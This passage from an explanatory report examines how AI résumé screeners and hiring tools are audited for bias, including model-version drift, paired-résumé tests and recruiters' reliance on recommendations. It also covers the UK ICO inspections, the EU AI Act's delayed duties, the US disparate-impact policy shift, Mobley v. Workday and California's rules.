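The vote did better, but two weak models can outvote a strong one. Castleman and colleagues found that even a larger model from the same family, Llama 3.1 8B, often failed to choose the better candidate. Adding noise would also reduce this bias, so an employer should check that the vote still picks good candidates.

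A comparison of demographic groups could easily miss a screener's preference for résumés written with a particular language model. Suppose a screener passes 50 percent of applicants who use its favored model and 35 percent of equally good applicants who don't. If 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women use that model, 44 percent of men and 41 percent of women pass. The impact ratio is 0.93, although the choice of writing tool matters far more than the applicant's sex. A reviewer could detect the preference by rewriting a few hundred résumés with that model and submitting both versions.

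### When the tool changes between audits

New York requires a screener to have been audited within the past year, but it can change many times in that period. The employer writes a new job description for every vacancy, someone edits the prompt, and the AI company releases a new model. In the test by Gao and colleagues, three successive OpenAI models passed 91, 48 and 78 percent of the same kind of candidates. An employer that kept its prompt but switched between these models would change both the number of people it interviewed and the racial gap. The choice of setting can also matter. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that "fast" and "slow" models from the same provider rated résumés differently.

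Annual figures can hide the effect of replacing a model. Suppose a screener passes 50 percent of men and 50 percent of women until the vendor replaces its model at the end of June. From July, it passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women. If equal numbers apply in each half of the year, the annual rates are 50 and 42.5 percent, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85, while the ratio for the model now in use is 0.70. An auditor could separate the two periods only if the vendor had recorded which model scored each applicant.

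The employer should therefore keep a dated record of the model version, settings, prompt, job description and parser, and whenever one of these changes, rerun a fixed set of paired résumés. The number of pairs depends on how small a gap the employer wants to detect. If a new name changes the answer in 10 percent of pairs, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point gap needs about 300 pairs. Detecting a 1-point gap takes about 8,000. A model can screen that many résumés quickly, which would be impossible for human recruiters.

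The test has to resemble the real screener. Karvonen and Marks would have found almost nothing if they had used only a simple prompt. When a model compares two résumés, the auditor must also vary their order. If a model picks whichever résumé comes first 60 percent of the time and the auditor always puts the one with the white-sounding name first, the audit will show a 20-point racial gap caused entirely by the order. *Beyond the Name* warns that audits typically don't check for such effects.

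Paired résumés can't replace selection rates from real applicants, who differ in their employers, colleges and work histories as well as their names.

### Whether recruiters correct the recommendations

Employers often answer worries about biased software by pointing out that a person makes the decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online. Each participant read five résumés for a job and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers excluded any trial in which a participant chose that person.

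Participants therefore had to choose either two white candidates and one other, or one white candidate and two others. The headline result, that people followed biased recommendations up to 90 percent of the time, refers to this choice. It doesn't mean that 90 percent of those selected were white. The table shows the results for high-status jobs and the implied impact ratios for whichever group did worse.

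| The software's recommendations | Participants who chose two white candidates | Implied impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.99 |
| Moderately favored white candidates | 75% | 0.71 |
| Recommended only white candidates | 90% | 0.58 |
| Moderately favored the other group | 25% | 0.71 |
| Recommended only the other group | 9% | 0.57 |

Participants treated the groups almost equally when they had no recommendations, but reproduced the software's bias almost exactly when it was moderate. They resisted slightly when the bias was extreme, but not nearly enough to correct it. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

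The participants weren't professional recruiters, had little time and faced no consequences. Hiring experience made no clear difference within the sample, though most people had little or none. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, also found that people risked relying too much on AI rankings when choosing from them. Reminding people of their responsibility, or explaining the AI's possible shortcomings, didn't change how their search for information affected the quality of their choices. The researchers behind the 528-person experiment argue in a Brookings article that rules requiring a person in the process don't solve this problem.

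Evidence from working recruiters is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyzed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where a model suggests candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The model's lists were less balanced between men and women than the lists recruiters made without it. The lists were most balanced when recruiters looked at the model's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves.

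Differences between the two settings could explain this. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and sex. Its recruiters contact about 23 people per vacancy and can add people the model missed, while participants in the American experiment could only choose three of the five résumés they received.

However, the Danish recruiters decided when to use the suggestions, often according to how difficult the vacancy seemed, so some of the difference may come from the jobs. An employer could get a clearer answer by hiding the suggestions for a random sample of vacancies and comparing whom its recruiters choose with and without them.

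## Laws and lawsuits that ask how a tool was built

Most outsiders in the earlier cases saw only what a vendor agreed to show them or what any customer could buy. Regulators and courts can sometimes demand more, and several sets of rules now cover a tool's design as well as its results.

### What British inspectors examined

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the UK. Between August 2023 and May 2024 it inspected companies that make recruitment software, and it published its findings in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). The companies took part voluntarily, and the ICO does not name them. Inspectors read design documents, system specifications and policies, and interviewed technical and privacy staff. They covered the same ten areas at each company, including training data, accuracy, bias and human review. The inspections did not cover generative AI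 or tools that analyze biometric data, such as emotion detection in video interviews.

The inspectors made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97 percent of them in full and the rest in part.

Several of the faults would not have appeared in a table of selection rates. One company had divided its database at random into training, testing and validation data, but could not show that it kept them apart. A model tested on records it was trained on will look more accurate than it is. The same company had left its bias testing to an outside firm, which used only artificial data. Another vendor, which made game-based assessments, had not reviewed its risk assessments since 2019, despite several significant changes to the tool.

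A third company had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, relying on it being "at least better than random". The inspectors were fairly lenient because the tool gave only indicative grades and recruiters could correct them. They said that launching without such a test would usually be unacceptable for a tool that made decisions alone. Recruiters' ability to correct the grades may offer applicants little protection, since participants in the 528-person experiment often followed recommendations they thought were poor.

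Data protection law also gives inspectors a reason to ask about individual features. A company may process only the personal information it needs for a stated purpose, so it should be able to explain why its tool needs each item. A pipeline reviewer asks a similar question. But the law doesn't directly address whether a manager's rating is a good measure of sales ability, so a vendor could justify all its data and still have a bad target.

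### Guessing ethnicity from a name

Several companies tested for bias by guessing applicants' ethnicity or gender, often from their names, instead of asking them. The ICO concluded that the guesses were not accurate enough to test for bias, and that companies often made them without a lawful basis or the applicant's knowledge. Some tools also let recruiters filter candidates by the guessed characteristics.

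Wrong guesses about race tend to make groups look more alike. Suppose equal numbers of white and Black people apply, and a tool passes 50 percent of the white applicants and 35 percent of the Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.70. If the vendor guesses race correctly three-quarters of the time for both groups, a quarter of the people it labels Black are white, and a quarter of those it labels white are Black. About 39 percent of the people labeled Black and 46 percent of those labeled white then pass, so the vendor reports a ratio of 0.84.

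Many of the companies used the four-fifths rule as their minimum, so an error like this could make a failing tool appear to pass. An auditor who received only the finished figures would have no reason to suspect it. The inspectors discovered the problem by asking where the labels came from, so even an outcome test needs someone to examine how it was made.

The ICO suggests an optional survey after the assessment instead. This would give more accurate labels, but for fewer people.

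### The follow-up with employers

In March 2026 the ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a report on the companies that use these tools. It draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. These were also voluntary, and the ICO says they were not an audit. The report found that many employers were probably letting software make decisions with no meaningful human involvement. UK law gives applicants extra protection in that situation, including the right to contest the decision, but many of the employers didn't think the rules applied to them.

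Part of the reason is the number of applications. One company received about 10,000 a year for 100 jobs and gave a personality assessment to everyone who met the basic requirements. Spending five minutes on each of the 9,900 people it turned down would take a recruiter 825 hours. Employers buy the software to avoid this work, and the ICO noticed the conflict most when employers were rejecting people.

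The ICO's *Key findings* add that only a few employers regularly reviewed outcomes for bias and made sure the developer had tested for fairness. Some employers had not completed the required risk assessment before using a tool, and many of the assessments the ICO read lacked required parts. The ICO looked at procedures, not who got the jobs, so its findings don't show how many applicants these gaps harmed.

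Data protection authorities in the EU plan to examine recruitment using AI as their joint enforcement topic for 2027, according to *Actualité du CEPD*, a notice from the CNIL, the French authority. The EDPB, the board on which they all sit, chose the topic on November 11, 2026.

### What the EU will require of vendors

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for how companies develop high-risk systems, including AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The Act makes an exception for narrow tasks that don't materially influence a decision, but the exception doesn't cover tools that profile people, and predicting someone's performance at work is a form of profiling. The table applies the Act's main duties to the sales assessment described earlier.

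| Duty | What it would mean for the sales assessment |
|---|---|
| Training data | The vendor records where the ratings came from, how it cleaned them and what it assumes they measure. It checks for bias, and the data must be sufficiently representative of the people who will take the assessment. |
| Documentation | The vendor explains its main design choices, what the model is meant to optimize and how it tested the result. It keeps this file for ten years. |
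| Human oversight | The vendor designs the tool so that a recruiter can understand its limits and override a score. The employer gives the job to someone with the training and authority to do so. |
| Monitoring | The vendor collects evidence of how the tool performs after launch. The employer watches for problems, reports them and keeps the system's logs for at least six months. |

The duty to state what the data are supposed to measure is especially useful. The head of sales chose ratings because every representative had one, and the vendor could no longer just accept that choice. It would have to write down why it believes that highly rated representatives sell well. But the Act sets no minimum correlation with job performance and no limit on the gap between groups. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so a vendor with a weak justification might satisfy an undemanding official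 by documenting that justification neatly.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, which the National Law Review confirms include employment.

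Even then, the Act will cover a privately sold tool already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor could therefore launch a product in November 2027 and avoid most of the duties by keeping the design largely the same. That would be difficult for a company like Talenteria, which updates its software often, but easier for one that sells a fixed questionnaire and scoring formula.

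The amendment may also make bias testing more accurate. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. A vendor that can lawfully use people's actual ethnicity has less reason to guess it from their names.

### Who would see the European evidence

Under the Act, vendors of hiring tools check their own compliance, though some other products require an outside assessor. The vendor reviews its own documents, signs a declaration and enters the tool in a public EU database. The entry describes the tool's purpose and, briefly, its inputs and logic, but doesn't include the training data or the full test results.

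National authorities can demand much more, including the documentation and the training data. They can also obtain the source code if they need it and other ways of checking have failed. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can access documents too. A company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

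Outsiders will therefore see the evidence only if an authority asks for it. New York's experience suggests this is a serious weakness, because the city's enforcement department missed most of the potential problems that state auditors found in the same documents. An authority that receives hundreds of pages about a model will need staff who can judge whether a validation sample was too small.

Employers will receive instructions that cover the tool's accuracy and known risks. An applicant significantly affected by a decision will be able to ask the employer to explain the tool's role in it and the main reasons for the outcome, but not to hand over the vendor's tests.

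### Validation and alternatives in an American case

By contrast, US discrimination law considers results before design, because an employer has to justify its tool only after a plaintiff has shown an unequal result.

To justify a tool under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer has to produce much of the paperwork that a pipeline reviewer would request. An employer that relies on a correlation between scores and job performance has to document 34 "essential" items, including a full description of the performance measure, how people observed and recorded it, and any statistical adjustments. If the sales company had left out everyone without a full year of ratings, the plaintiff's expert would probably learn that from these records.

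Even before that, plaintiffs normally have to name the particular practice that caused the disparity, although they can challenge the whole process if its parts can't be separated for analysis. Naming the practice is hard for an applicant who doesn't know that reaction time affects the score.

Knowing what else the vendor could have built may not settle whether a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. Suppose that without the reaction-time game, the sales assessment would pass 47 women in 100 instead of 40, and its correlation with managers' ratings would fall from 0.29 to 0.28. The vendor calculated both correlations from the same 400 representatives. If the two versions' scores correlate at 0.95, the 0.01 difference has a margin of error of about 0.03.

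Nobody can tell from these data which version predicts better, so the plaintiff can't prove that the alternative is just as good and the employer can't prove that it is worse. The outcome may therefore depend on how a court treats that uncertainty, which is one of the things the federal government now wants to change.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told the EEOC and other federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases a low priority, JURIST reports. According to Bloomberg Government, the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the disparate-impact theory. Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026) links the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion to the same order.

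The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), interprets disparate-impact law as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. It doesn't reject every disparate-impact claim, but it makes each stage of a case harder for the plaintiff.

An employer would need to show only that its practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The sales company could say that quick reactions help in conversation, and it probably wouldn't need a validation study. The plaintiff would have to prove that the assessment itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would work "just as well", taking its cost into account. If the alternative's effectiveness were reasonably debatable, the employer would win. The version without the game would fail this test because the difference of 0.01 is smaller than the margin of error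 of 0.03, which leaves its effectiveness clearly debatable.

The office mainly argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It cites New Haven's decision to throw out its firefighters' exam. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

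The hardest precedent for this view is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case in which the Supreme Court first accepted disparate-impact claims. Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The office replies that there was still a serious risk that the company intended to discriminate, since it had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That history is persuasive about Duke Power, but the Court wrote that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation". In 1991 Congress also wrote the stages of a disparate-impact case into the statute.

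The opinion treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. On that view, pymetrics's search for models that satisfied the four-fifths rule and HireVue's penalty for racial gaps could both be unlawful. A vendor that drops a feature because nobody can connect it to the job has a reason that doesn't depend on race, so a pipeline review may be easier to defend under the opinion than repeatedly adjusting a model's pass rates.

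The office also objects that employers have to analyze results by race to find out whether the Guidelines require them to validate a test. This is a fair criticism of a rule that makes validation depend on adverse impact. But it could equally be a reason to ask employers for evidence about every test, whatever the pass rates, which is the opposite of what the opinion does.

Lawyers disagree about how far the opinion reaches. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, writes that it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. Neither describes it as a court ruling, and Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026) points out that the opinion leaves Title VII unchanged and that people can still sue. But they will have less help comparing alternative models,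 which takes experts and money that the EEOC could supply more easily than a rejected applicant can.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known private lawsuit over hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday in federal court in California. Workday sells recruiting software to employers. Mobley alleges that the company's recommendation system discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Four other people over 40 joined him, saying they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers had rejected them almost every time without an interview.

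The case against Workday is unusual because Workday is the software vendor, not the employer. In 2024 the judge allowed claims against it to proceed on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. If courts accept that theory, a vendor could have to defend its own design in court. New York's audit law instead places the duties on the employer.

In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a low bar for this. One dispute was whether the applicants had enough in common, because some employers can switch features of the software on or off, according to Midpage's summary of the order. People had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to Wiggins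 Childs (2026), one of the law firms bringing the case.

Workday has kept trying to end the lawsuit. In January 2026, according to HR Dive, the company argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as two appeals courts elsewhere have held. The judge refused to dismiss the case. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026) described it as still pending in April, and lawyers at Duane Morris discuss a further decision in June on a motion to dismiss. That decision did not settle whether the software discriminates, and no court appears to have done so by late 2026.

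The plaintiffs knew they had been rejected, but they had to make their claims about the software before they could examine it or its training data. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, explains that they claim the tools rely on biased training data or copy employers' past discrimination. The next stage is discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant information, within reasonable limits. Afterwards, Workday can ask the judge to break up the collective, and the judge will then examine the evidence more strictly.

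In discovery, the plaintiffs can ask what Workday's models predict, which records it trained them on, which features each employer switched on and what Workday's bias tests found. They can also question its engineers under oath. Workday can object that a request is irrelevant or too burdensome, and the judge can let only the lawyers and their experts see trade secrets. The plaintiffs' experts could therefore learn more than the public ever will, especially if the case settles. Little of what Workday has handed over seems to be public so far.

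The age claim may also lead to fewer questions about design than a race claim would. An employer can defend itself against an age claim by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and there is no later stage where the plaintiff can win by showing a less discriminatory alternative. Workday might therefore win even if a slightly different model would have recommended many more people over 40. But the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age claims out of its 2026 opinion, so its new reading of Title VII doesn't directly weaken the age claim.

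### How California treats anti-bias testing

California has moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since October 1, 2025, rules from its Civil Rights Council have applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. The rules cover software that only helps a person decide, so an employer couldn't avoid them by giving a recruiter's opinion 60 percent of the weight. A company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf can count as the employer's agent.

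The rules make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence when someone sues, but they don't require anyone to test. A court can consider the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the tests, their results, and the employer's response.

Suppose two employers face the same claim about the sales assessment. One has a vendor's report from three years ago that pools applicants for many jobs. The other checked the assessment on its own applicants last spring, found a gap, and replaced the reaction-time game with a mock sales call. Both can say they tested for bias, but the second has much better evidence. An employer that found the gap and did nothing might be worse off than if it had never looked. That risk could discourage some companies from testing, although they would then have to explain why they hadn't.

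Employers must also keep relevant records for four years, including data used to develop or customize a system for them. For an off-the-shelf tool, however, most of the development records may belong to the vendor, so the employer may not have them to keep.

The April 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, so California's approach may face a challenge.

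### One tool under each set of rules

Suppose the vendor of the sales assessment adds a feature that records whether an applicant used a phone or a computer. Among current staff, computer users had higher ratings, but only because the company gives laptops to its senior representatives, so the feature has nothing to do with selling ovens. The new version still passes 50 percent of men and 50 percent of women, and its pass rates are also equal across race and age groups, but some good applicants fail because they don't own a computer.

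| Rules | Who would look at the feature? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's bias audit | Nobody has to | The employer publishes impact ratios of 1 |
| UK data protection law | An ICO inspector, if the company agrees to an audit or the ICO investigates | The vendor has to explain why it needs the information, and probably can't |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The vendor, and a national authority if it asks for the file | The vendor should notice when it documents its data and assumptions, but might not |
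| Title VII | Probably nobody | A disparate-impact claim fails because there is no disparity |
| Age discrimination law, as in Mobley | Probably nobody | The claim fails for the same reason |
| California's rules | The employer, if it chooses to test thoroughly | There is no disparity to justify, but the records may survive for a later case |

The British inspector has the best chance of finding the feature, because an inspector can ask why a tool needs a piece of information regardless of which applicants passed. But the ICO's published inspections covered a limited number of vendors that volunteered. The European rules will reach far more vendors, but will rely more on each vendor to be honest about its own work.

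The American results could be different for a single employer. For example, most older applicants for one warehouse job might use public library computers, while most younger ones use phones. The feature would then favor older applicants for that job, while the opposite pattern elsewhere kept the overall rates equal. US age discrimination law doesn't protect younger workers from a preference for older ones, but if the gap were between races or sexes instead, a plaintiff could bring a claim and ask for the vendor's files.

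The applicant who failed because she used a phone would learn very little under any of these rules. In the EU she could eventually ask the employer for the main reasons for its decision, but the employer could give a useful answer only if the vendor had told it that device type affected the score.
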